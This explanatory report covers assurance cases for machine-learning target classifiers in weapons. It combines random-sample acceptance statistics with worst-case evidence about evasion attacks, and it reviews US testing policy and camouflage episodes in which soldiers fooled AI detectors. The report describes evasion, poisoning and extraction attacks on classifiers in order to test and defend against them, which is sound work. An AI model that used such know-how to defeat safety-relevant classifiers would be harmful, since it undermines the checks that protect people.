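# Assurance arguments that combine statistical acceptance tests with worst-case adversarial evidence for military AI

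## What is a two-part assurance argument for a weapon?

A two-part assurance argument is a structured case that a weapon component built with machine learning, meaning its software learned its behaviour from examples instead of following programmed rules, is acceptable for a particular military use. In the statistical part, testers draw situations at random from those the weapon will probably meet and count how often the component gets them wrong. The other part concerns an enemy who manipulates what the sensors see to make the component fail. An official then decides whether the two parts together are good enough.

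The argument has two parts because a random test measures how often failures occur by chance, but an enemy can cause them deliberately. If a classifier mislabels one scene in a thousand, an enemy who learns how to reproduce that scene can cause the error every time. Testers of armour and radios have long known a version of this problem, but learned software makes it worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

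### The terms, and an invented weapon

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. In an invented example, the munition's camera feeds a classifier that sorts the vehicles in view into military targets and everything else.

The munition's operational profile is the probability distribution over the situations it will meet, such as desert, snow, dusk, vehicles half hidden by trees, and civilian trucks. Before taking the product, the buyer runs an acceptance test, which has a pass mark fixed in advance. In the simplest version, the zero-failure test, testers draw a fixed number of scenes at random from the operational profile, and the component passes only if it gets every one right. The invented classifier got all 299 scenes right, which is enough to claim with 95% statistical confidence that it fails in fewer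 than 1% of scenes.

An evasion attack is a change to the scene or the input, made while the weapon is in use and meant to cause a wrong output. An attacker might paint a pattern on a tank's roof or bolt on panels that alter the tank's outline. No weapon can withstand an attacker with unlimited means, so analysts define an attacker bound, which specifies what the attacker knows about the classifier, what access, equipment and time the attacker has, and which changes to the scene are allowed. Suppose they have also established that an attacker within the bound can make the invented classifier fail in at most 40% of scenes.

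Both figures can be true of the same classifier, and a little notation shows why. Let $D$ be the operational profile, $f(x)$ the classifier's answer in scene $x$, $y(x)$ the right answer, and $A(x)$ the set of all versions of scene $x$ that an attacker within the bound could produce. The natural failure rate is

$$p_N = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y(x)\,]$$

and the failure rate under the worst permitted attack is

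$$p_A = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x') \neq y(x) \text{ for some } x' \in A(x)\,].$$

The scene is random in both formulas, but in the second the attacker then picks the worst permitted version of it. An attacker can always leave a scene alone, so $p_A$ is never smaller than $p_N$, though it can be close to one even when $p_N$ is close to zero. The 299 clean trials are evidence about $p_N$ and put almost no limit on $p_A$.

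The 40% figure is an upper limit, which attack results alone can't establish. A red team, meaning testers who play the enemy, might defeat the classifier in 25 scenes out of 100. That would show that $p_A$ is probably around 25% or higher, but a cleverer team might have defeated the classifier in 60. An upper limit needs either a mathematical guarantee or a good argument that the search for attacks was thorough. The example assumes that the analysts had one of these.

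### Assurance cases and accreditation

An assurance case is a documented set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) are most concerned with the connecting argument. Testers gather evidence from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, using the sample points and measures they chose. Each of these has to correspond to reality in the field before the evidence supports a claim about the fielded weapon. Without an argument for that correspondence, a programme can have sound tests and clear claims but no good reason to infer the claims from the tests. Richard and colleagues write about AI agents and exclude classical machine learning, but their point about structure also applies to the munition. The 299 trials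 are evidence of how it will perform in war only if the test scenes resemble the scenes in the war.

They also separate three jobs that people often confuse. Testers produce data, and evaluators judge the data against criteria. Someone, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the weapon, weighing that judgement alongside military need, cost and schedule.

Here, "accreditation" means an authority's official decision that a model or system, including a learned classifier, is acceptable for a stated use. US defense rules use the word in a narrower, formal sense for models and simulations. Before evaluators rely on a simulated battlefield, for example, an authority has to accept it as fit for that purpose. A "model" in those rules is a representation of something else, such as an aircraft or a battle, whereas a machine-learning model is a component of the weapon itself.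 In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense warns readers about these two meanings of "model" and leaves a fuller treatment of accrediting data and models to later editions. For the weapon as a whole, US officials would more often speak of certification or a fielding decision.

### The argument as a tree

For the invented munition, the case looks like this:

- **Top claim:** the classifier is acceptable for finding military vehicles in the stated region, seasons and type of operation.
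  - **Natural-conditions claim:** when nobody is trying to make it fail, it fails in fewer than 1% of scenes drawn from the operational profile. *Evidence:* 299 random trials without a failure.
  - **Bounded-attacker claim:** an adversary within the stated bound can make it fail in at most 40% of scenes. *Evidence:* worst-case analysis and attack trials.
  - **Coverage condition:** every situation that matters for the stated use falls under one claim or the other.

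The tree covers only the classifier's mistakes. A real case would also have branches for the warhead, the operators and the law of war, and the top claim would need a reason for regarding 1% and 40% as tolerable.

The coverage condition is easy to overlook because no test establishes it. If the army sends the munition to a region whose civilian trucks look unlike any in the operational profile, the natural-conditions claim doesn't cover them, and the bounded-attacker claim doesn't apply because no enemy has done anything. If the enemy captures an intact munition and copies the classifier, but the analysts had assumed an attacker who could only watch from outside, the 40% ceiling no longer applies, even though the weapon hasn't changed. Someone has to argue that such situations are unlikely, limit the stated use to exclude them, or accept the risk openly.

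The two claims can also leave a gap between them. Crews hang netting and branches on vehicles to hide them from human eyes, without considering classifiers. If the statisticians exclude camouflaged vehicles because camouflage is enemy action, and the attack analysts exclude them because nobody aimed the camouflage at the software, then neither claim covers one of the most common sights on a battlefield.

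### What US rules already ask for

US policy already requires both kinds of evidence. The main document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December 2024, which governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Live fire testing checks whether it survives enemy action and is lethal enough.

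For the statistical part, the manual describes four data sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on a second. They share a third, the ordinary test set, with the government's testers. The fourth is the independent test set, which shares no items with the others and which developers never see. It must be operationally representative, and testers are supposed to enlarge it over time so that it covers the operational space "with statistical significance".

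That comes close to what a natural-conditions claim needs. However, the independent set must also contain examples unlike the training data, to show robustness in changing conditions, and some of it may be synthetic. These are sensible things to test, but once testers deliberately add unusual cases, the set is no longer a random sample from the operational profile, so its overall failure rate doesn't directly estimate $p_N$. The testers would have to keep a purely random portion separate or reweight the results.

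On the adversarial side, live fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". These bear on the tree in different places:

| Technique | What the adversary does | Where it bears on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deceives the system into a wrong result | The bounded-attacker claim directly |
| Interrogation | Queries the system to learn about it | The attacker bound, by adding to what the adversary knows |
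| Extraction | Recovers information, such as a copy of the model | The attacker bound, in the same way |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with data used for training, validation or testing | Both claims, since tampered test data could make the 299 clean trials worthless |

The Department of Defense manual defines evasion as any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, which is broader than the meaning of "evasion attack". Its definition of extraction is also loose, and the table uses the sense common among security researchers.

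The parent document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), similarly requires operational tests of weapons in general to cover the full range of natural and man-made environments and the full range of threats expected during the programme's life. A single field trial may well include both bad weather and a hostile force, so its raw results won't be sorted into the two branches of the tree.

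The manual has no rule for combining the results. Its one-sentence paragraph on analysis refers testers to the parent instruction and another manual. In the parent instruction, the Department of Defense encourages evaluators to pool data from different stages of testing with Bayesian or similar methods. Pooling helps when several tests measure the same quantity, but $p_N$ and $p_A$ are different quantities, and pooling their trials would give an estimate of neither. The manual also sets no minimum strength for the attacker, so a programme could apparently meet its wording with a weak red team.

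It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward), generative AI or other advanced types. The invented classifier, trained on labelled pictures, belongs to the part of the field that the manual treats as most mature, but much of the AI that the US military now uses does not. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude, a generative model, within a targeting platform to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

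### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Official documents use two names for the same department. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order making "Department of War" a secondary title for the Department of Defense, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In late October 2026 the new title still rested on that order, and bills to put it into law were pending in Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*. Newer documents such as the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), on cyber testing during development, use the new name, while older "DoD" issuances remain in force.

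No replacement for Manual 5000.101 seems to have appeared. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed the December 2024 version of the parent instruction in mid-2026. But other policy may weaken the manual without amending it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory testing requirements, and it called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. Congress requires operational and live fire testing of major weapons, but the list of AI attack techniques appears only in the manual, so the board could probably waive it. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or money to the work.

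The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a standardised assessment framework for the AI models the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The framework could eventually help if it included a rule for weighing the two kinds of evidence, though the requirement as LawAI describes it doesn't call for one.

### How much of this is practice

The individual elements of a two-part argument are already in policy, and official advice recommends the assurance-case format. The complete structure, which states both an attacker bound and a coverage condition, is still a proposal. No public document from a US weapons programme appears to set out such an argument, though classified programmes may have done so.

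The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for test teams working while engineers can still change a design. It recommends breaking a top-level claim into subclaims until each is specific enough to support with concrete evidence. It also recommends recording "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, with an answer to each. It notes that overall confidence in the resulting assurance case can be hard to determine. A separate entry on adversarial testing warns that assumptions about adversary behaviour may not match real threats. The guidebook also tells teams to document their risk tolerance before deployment. A team could build a two-part case by following all of this guidance, but the guidebook isn't binding.

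The nearest published proposal is *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues at the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It starts from the problem that separate review teams can all miss the same weakness. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws in a robot but doesn't check whether subtly altered images could fool its AI model. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't check whether a hostile sensor input could make it move dangerously. The robot passes both reviews with the weakness unfixed.

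Kapusta and colleagues propose one top-level claim, roughly that the system will do its job within its defined scope without unacceptable risk, and a single assurance case that gathers the evidence from every office. The same reader would then see both the statistical and the adversarial results, which is most of what the two-part argument needs from an organisation. However, they don't divide the claim into one part for natural conditions and another for attack. They treat adversaries as one external cause of risk among others, and leave the methods, criteria and acceptable levels of risk to each programme.

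The evidence about what programmes do is only indirect. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. The office surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The survey wasn't about attack testing, and its sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects.

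According to Legis1, the same auditors also found that staff cuts and reorganisation have weakened the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, affecting oversight of 173 weapon programmes. That office issued Manual 5000.101, and its director approves any exceptions for the programmes the office oversees.

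## What does a random-sample acceptance test show?

A random-sample acceptance test puts an upper limit on how often a component fails in situations like those sampled. For the invented munition, 299 trials without a failure supported the claim that the classifier fails in fewer than 1% of scenes. The 1% figure comes from a short calculation whose assumptions are easy to violate.

### The zero-failure test

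Suppose the classifier fails in a fraction $p$ of scenes. It gets one random scene right with probability $1-p$, and if the trials are independent it gets $n$ in a row right with probability $(1-p)^n$. So a bad classifier can pass by luck. Let $p$ be the highest failure rate the buyer will accept and $C$ the confidence the buyer wants. A classifier that fails at rate $p$ or worse should pass with probability at most $1-C$:

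$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For 95% confidence and a 1% limit, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, $n$ is roughly $3/p$, so lowering the failure-rate limit tenfold requires about ten times as many trials.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If buyers gave this test to many classifiers that all failed in 1% of scenes, about 5% of them would pass. This doesn't mean that a classifier that has passed has a 95% chance of being good, because if a factory made only bad classifiers, every one that passed would be bad.

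### Allowing a few failures

The zero-failure test is short but harsh. A classifier that fails in only 0.1% of scenes, ten times better than the buyer requires, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. The buyer can be more forgiving by allowing up to $m$ failures in a longer test, with $n$ chosen so that

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \le 1-C.$$

The same formula, solved for $p$ instead of $n$, gives the exact upper limit after a test with $m$ failures. At 95% confidence the results are:

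| Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate after 299 trials | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a classifier with a true rate of 0.1% passes the test in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 1.58% | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 2.09% | 628 | 97% |

The buyer has to choose a row before testing starts. If testers plan for 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a classifier can pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473. For a classifier with a 1% failure rate, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

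A test with a larger sample can allow many failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car's stop-sign detector that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss fewer than 0.2% of signs. With 100,000 test images, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149, or just under 0.15%. The limit is set below 0.2% because a worse detector could do well on the sample by luck.

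### Confidence as a probability

In an assurance case, "confidence" usually means an assessor's probability that a claim is true. Getting that from test results takes Bayesian inference. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the assessor treats the failure rate as an uncertain quantity, gives it a probability distribution before the test (the prior), and updates that distribution on the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, $n$ clean trials give

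$$\Pr(p \le b \mid n \text{ clean trials}) = 1-(1-b)^{n+1}.$$

For 99% confidence that a component's failure rate is below one in a thousand, the Bayesian calculation requires 4,602 trials without a failure, the figure Littlewood and Wright (2007) use in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The zero-failure formula requires 4,603. Although the numbers are almost equal, only the Bayesian calculation supports a statement about the probability that this particular component's failure rate is that low, and only for someone who accepts the prior.

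A uniform prior implies an even chance, before testing, that the component fails more than half the time. Assessors usually know more than that, but seldom enough to justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference does not require one. The assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, and the analyst searches all the priors consistent with them for the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

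Conservative assumptions about the prior can greatly increase the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, set a target of 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure. A uniform prior requires 4,602 clean demands. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the software needs 46,861 clean demands. If it fails once, the totals rise to 9,229 under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one. For some sets of stated beliefs, a single failure makes the target unreachable however many clean demands follow.

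### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these formulas, Bayesian or not, treat the trials as independent, and 299 frames from one flight are not 299 independent trials. If the classifier misreads a truck in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next. Salako and Zhao allow for this with a parameter $\lambda$, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of $n$ clean trials is then

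$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When $\lambda=p$, this reduces to the independent case. For a classifier with a 1% failure rate, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 raises the chance of passing 299 trials from 5% to 22%, and setting it to 0.9 raises it to 73%. This happens because failures cluster, so long runs without a failure are common even when the overall failure rate is bad. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and they show how an assessor can include doubt about independence in the prior.

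It is easier to defend the assumption that test trials are independent if the software starts each trial with no memory of earlier ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limits its method to tasks that each begin in a new session, which excludes agents and long conversations, where memory links one task to the next. A munition that tracks a vehicle from frame to frame has a similar memory, so its testers should probably count each engagement, not each frame, as one trial.

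Testers also need a reliable way to tell success from failure, which software engineers call an oracle. For the munition, the oracle is whoever or whatever labels the vehicles in the test scenes. Littlewood and Wright constructed a case in which a long run without failures lowers confidence in the system. Their assessor begins 99.6% confident that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and assigns a probability of about 0.6% to the oracle being faulty and passing anything. After 17,921 tests without a failure, the assessor is only 67% confident in the system and puts the probability of a faulty oracle at 47%, because a faulty oracle has become a serious alternative explanation for such a long run. Littlewood and Wright found these numbers by searching for an extreme example, so the effect may be rare in practice, but testers can guard against it with little effort by planting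 known errors and checking that the oracle catches them.

Finally, the test result applies only if the system stays the same. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense expects continuous retraining to make fixed test configurations "a thing of the past", and failure-free trials of one version aren't random trials of the next. Even repairing a fault raises this problem. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

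### When the operational profile is wrong

A test sample can also be random and still come from the wrong distribution. Suppose the munition's classifier fails in 0.2% of ordinary scenes but in 20% of scenes with snow at dusk. If such scenes make up a fraction $w$ of the profile, the overall failure rate is

$$p_N = 0.002\,(1-w) + 0.20\,w.$$

In the real theatre, snow at dusk accounts for 5% of scenes, so the classifier's true failure rate is 1.19% and it doesn't meet the 1% requirement. The testers worked mostly from summer footage, and snow at dusk accounts for only 0.5% of the scenes they drew from. The expected failure rate in their sample is therefore 0.30%. This gives the classifier a 41% chance of passing 299 trials, compared with 3% if the test set had the same mix of scenes as the theatre.

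More trials from the same footage would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. If the testers learn the true share of snow at dusk, they can reweight their results, but 299 trials would include only one or two such scenes. Two trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78% in those scenes, so the testers would have to collect more footage of snow at dusk.

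Some scenes will fall outside the profile altogether. Kläs and colleagues handle these by assuming that the component always fails there. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability of such a scene and $p_{\text{test}}$ the upper limit from testing, the overall limit becomes

$$p_{\text{test}}(1-p_{\text{out}})+p_{\text{out}}.$$

If 0.5% of the munition's scenes will lie outside the tested scope, they use up half of its 1% failure allowance, and the zero-failure test needs 595 trials instead of 299. Kläs and colleagues concede that the estimate of this out-of-scope share, $p_{\text{out}}$, usually rests partly on expert judgement. The method at least includes that judgement in the calculation, where a reviewer can challenge it.

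### Building the estimate from cells

The snow example divides the world into two conditions. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide it into thousands of small cells. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory part-funded the work. The method estimates the natural failure rate $p_N$ in four steps:

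1. **Divide the input space into cells.** Each cell is a small region of similar inputs. In the image sets that the method draws on, examples with different right answers lie at least a minimum distance apart. Cells smaller than that distance should each have a single right answer.
2. **Estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell.** The analysts fit a smooth probability distribution to data from operation. This gives cell $i$ a weight $w_i$, its share of the operational profile.
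3. **Estimate the failure probability in each cell.** They draw random inputs from inside the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong, which gives $p_i$. If they know that a cell straddles a boundary between classes, they set $p_i$ to 1.
4. **Add up the cells.** The overall failure rate is the weighted sum

$$p_N = \sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

and the uncertainty in the estimates gives an upper limit on it.

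Their worked example uses a synthetic problem with inputs on a square, which they divided into 250 by 250 cells. The unweighted average failure rate across cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how common its inputs were raised the rate to 0.49%, because the errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were most common.

But the classifier's error on ordinary held-out test data was 1.8%, far above the method's upper limit of just under 0.49%. If the held-out data match the profile, both numbers should estimate the same quantity. Part of the gap may come from cells that contain no data. The right answers there are unknown, so Dong and colleagues use the classifier's own majority answer, which makes a cell that the classifier consistently gets wrong look almost perfect. They assume that the classifier does better than chance in every cell, and acknowledge that this assumption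 would fail where it performs very badly.

Images have too many dimensions to divide up fully, so Dong and colleagues compress each one into a few numbers, estimate the weights in the compressed space, and test only a sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes and gas tanks. They also traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to equipment it was inspecting. They proposed deciding how reliable the vehicle should be by comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but warned that there may be too little data on how well people do the job.

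The cell method was also tested on a wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign in a physical setting. The estimates stabilised as more cells were sampled. The only direct check against another method used an 11-input hospital tool for patients with cancer and COVID-19, where the cell method agreed with an estimate from 100,000 plain random samples. This is good evidence that the calculation works on a small problem, but little evidence about whether anyone can learn the operational profile of a battlefield.

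The method's stated limits mostly concern that profile. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class, so their data don't reflect how often each class occurs in use. Dong and colleagues also assume that inputs are spread evenly within a cell and that errors in the estimates are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. For images, they treat the sampling of cells as the main source of uncertainty and ignore errors in the weights and in the individual cell estimates. The model covers only classification, not whether the system locates an object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it.

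### Where an adversary breaks the inference

Dong and colleagues call their cell results robustness evidence, but the results don't show that a cell is safe from attack, because $p_i$ is an average over random inputs and an attacker needs only one bad input. For the cell around one handwritten digit, they estimated a chance of about six in $10^{19}$ that a random change would cause an error. A formal verification tool still couldn't prove that every change of that size was harmless. The tiny probability doesn't rule out a harmful change, though the tool's failure to prove safety doesn't show that one exists.

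If the trials were sound, 299 trials without a failure support the claim that $p_N$ is below 1%, even when there is an enemy. It follows that the classifier will fail on the next scene with probability below 1% only if that scene is another random draw from the operational profile. An attacker doesn't choose scenes at random, so the test doesn't support this second claim for scenes an attacker chooses.

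In the cell model, the attacker replaces the natural weights $w_i$ with new weights $q_i$, so the failure rate becomes $\sum_i q_i p_i$. Suppose one cell has a natural weight of one in 100,000 and the classifier always fails there. That cell adds 0.001 percentage points to $p_N$, and 299 random trials have a 0.3% chance of sampling it at least once. Testers would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds the cell without random sampling, and can make a vehicle look like the inputs in it, can raise its weight to 1.

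Some enemy behaviour is milder than this. The Department of Defense lists adversaries' responses to friendly tactics among the reasons a model's performance drifts after fielding. An enemy might simply start moving at dusk. If no cell becomes more than $K$ times as common as it was in the profile, then $q_i \le K w_i$ for every cell, and

$$\sum_i q_i\,p_i \le K\,p_N.$$

If no condition is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in the test profile, the test still supports a limit on the failure rate, but that limit is $K$ times as high. With a tenfold shift, a 1% limit becomes 10%. If an attacker always uses a cell with a weight of one in 100,000, $K$ is 100,000 and the limit exceeds 100%. A painted pattern that never occurs naturally has a weight of zero in the profile, so no finite $K$ covers it.

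## Where does natural variation end and deliberate attack begin?

Someone has to decide whether the natural-conditions claim or the bounded-attacker claim covers each condition the munition might meet. Rain is clearly natural, and a pattern optimised by computer to fool the classifier is clearly an attack. Much of what armies do to avoid being hit is harder to assign to either claim.

### Tyres on bombers and Marines in a box

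In 2023, satellite images showed tyres spread over the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, the aim was to confuse seekers that guide a missile by comparing its sensor's images with stored images of targets. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which have imaging infrared seekers. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

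Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a September 2024 panel that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings (transcript in *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank). The outlet treats this remark as confirmation, but it was narrower than that, and Moore didn't mention Russia in making it.

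Ukraine's later drone raid, Operation Spider's Web, was a poor test of whether the tyres work. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes drones closing in on tyre-covered Tu-95s and on two A-50 radar planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. The tyres were meant to disguise the planes from image-matching software, but the drones were remote-controlled, according to American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025).

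Marines used even simpler disguises to evade a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to detect people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from a book by Paul Scharre, a defense analyst. The Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

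Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. He also says the result doesn't indicate what AI could do by 2023. This is one anecdote about a narrowly trained model, but the Marines needed no technical knowledge and only a day to beat it.

Neither case resembles the attack that much of the research literature studies, in which someone changes an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Verification tools check a "neighbourhood" of small changes around each image. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) call the choice of neighbourhood arbitrary and point out that an attacker can just cover a stop sign. If analysts define the attacker bound as small pixel changes, tyres and cardboard boxes fall outside it, even if everyone agrees that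 using them is an attack.

### Four ways to draw the line

A team could sort conditions by asking any of these questions, with "yes" meaning attack:

- **Intent:** does the enemy create the condition in order to blind or deceive someone?
- **Design:** did the enemy devise it against this particular system?
- **Frequency:** will it become more common because the weapon is in service?
- **Sampling:** would testers have been unable to collect it in advance, at roughly the right frequency?

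The answers often disagree:

| Condition | Intent | Design | Frequency | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural |
| Fog and dust | Natural | Natural | Depends | Natural |
| Ordinary camouflage | Attack | Natural | Depends | Natural |
| Battlefield smoke | Depends | Natural | Depends | Natural |
| Wide-area jamming | Attack | Natural | Depends | Depends |
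| Decoys | Attack | Depends | Attack | Depends |
| Tyres on bombers | Attack | Depends | Attack | Attack in 2023, natural now |
| The Marines' disguises | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Patterns optimised against the model | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |

The table includes jamming because it can disrupt navigation, even though it doesn't affect a camera directly. The classifier then receives images of vehicles taken from heights and angles nobody planned for.

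The most familiar way to separate natural variation from attack is by intent, which the Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems uses to define evasion. But testers can't see intent in footage, where smoke from a burning truck may look just like a smokescreen. Intent also doesn't directly affect the statistics. If crews were already putting netting on a fifth of their vehicles before the munition existed, and they carry on as before, about a fifth of the vehicles in a random sample will have netting.

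The design line is too narrow, because an enemy can respond to a new weapon by using more of an old countermeasure, such as smoke. Where the sampling line falls depends on what testers thought of and when. For example, anyone could have filmed a man under a cardboard box before the DARPA exercise, but apparently nobody did.

Frequency is the best main criterion, because the random-sample test assumes that conditions are about as common in use as in the test. Reactions to a weapon are also sometimes easier to observe than motives. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires to Protect Its Bombers From Attack* reports that new paint schemes appeared on warships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet around the time Ukraine started using the Storm Shadow missile. The paint suppressed infrared and broke up each ship's silhouette. The technique was ordinary camouflage, but the timing suggests a response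 to the missile.

A change in how often conditions occur doesn't necessarily invalidate an acceptance test. If no condition becomes more than $K$ times as common as it was in the test, the test still supports a limit on the failure rate that is $K$ times as high. A condition with share $w$ can become at most $1/w$ times as common, so camouflage that already appears in 20% of scenes can increase at most fivefold.

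A workable rule would be to put a condition under the natural-conditions claim only if testers can sample it and justify a modest value of $K$. Attack analysts would handle everything else. Smoke would have to be split between the two claims. The operational profile would include the usual amount from burning vehicles, and the bounded-attacker claim would cover any extra smoke laid against the munition.

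Cases that could be either natural variation or deliberate attack need a default classification. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.08* (2013), a manual on nuclear weapon accidents, officials treat every accident or incident as a hostile act until the FBI proves otherwise. Treating doubtful conditions as attacks would also suit the munition, provided the attacker bound includes those conditions.

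This rule is weak because it relies on someone predicting how the enemy will react, and the prediction may not hold for long. Moore imagined spending six months teaching a model to recognise planes under tyres, only for the enemy to cover them with something else the next day. Gregory Allen, who chaired the panel, contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose makers can count on stop signs staying red. Testers can now add tyre-covered bombers to the operational profile because there are plenty of pictures of them, but the next covering still belongs under the bounded-attacker claim.

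So the team will have to sort the conditions again from time to time. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires programmes to plan how they will re-evaluate a system throughout its service life, as the system and the threats change. The team could review its sorting on the same schedule.

### Precedents from nuclear weapons and civil engineering

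US nuclear weapon designers have worked with a similar division for decades. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* defines normal environments as the expected conditions that a weapon must survive without losing reliability. Abnormal environments are those in which designers don't expect it to stay fully reliable, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire. Before anyone arms the weapon, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal ones.

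The abnormal limit applies once an accident has happened, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often planes crash. Similarly, the bounded-attacker claim limits the failure rate if an attack occurs, without estimating how often attacks will occur.

This division doesn't depend on who caused the condition, since a bullet or missile strike counts as abnormal, just as lightning does. Weapon engineers also speak of hostile environments, which are conditions created by an enemy's defences, such as radiation from a nuclear interceptor. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) defines a related term, "effects survivability", as the ability to withstand the effects of nuclear weapons. The numerical limits in the surety chapter apply only to accidental detonation. Theft and sabotage come under security, which relies on guards, barriers and mock attacks.

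A low accidental failure rate can't take the place of security. For example, a stronglink is a safety switch that blocks the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. Designers keep the probability that lightning or another natural source will activate it far below one in a million. But the switch doesn't protect against a person who sends the right pattern on purpose, so other measures have to stop that person.

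Even here, the two departments responsible disagree about where the line falls. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Abnormal Environment* defines an abnormal environment in that department's operations as one that people don't expect to occur, whereas the Department of Defense uses loss of reliability as the test. The munition's team would face the same choice over thick fog, because people expect fog in many theatres but don't expect a camera to work reliably in it.

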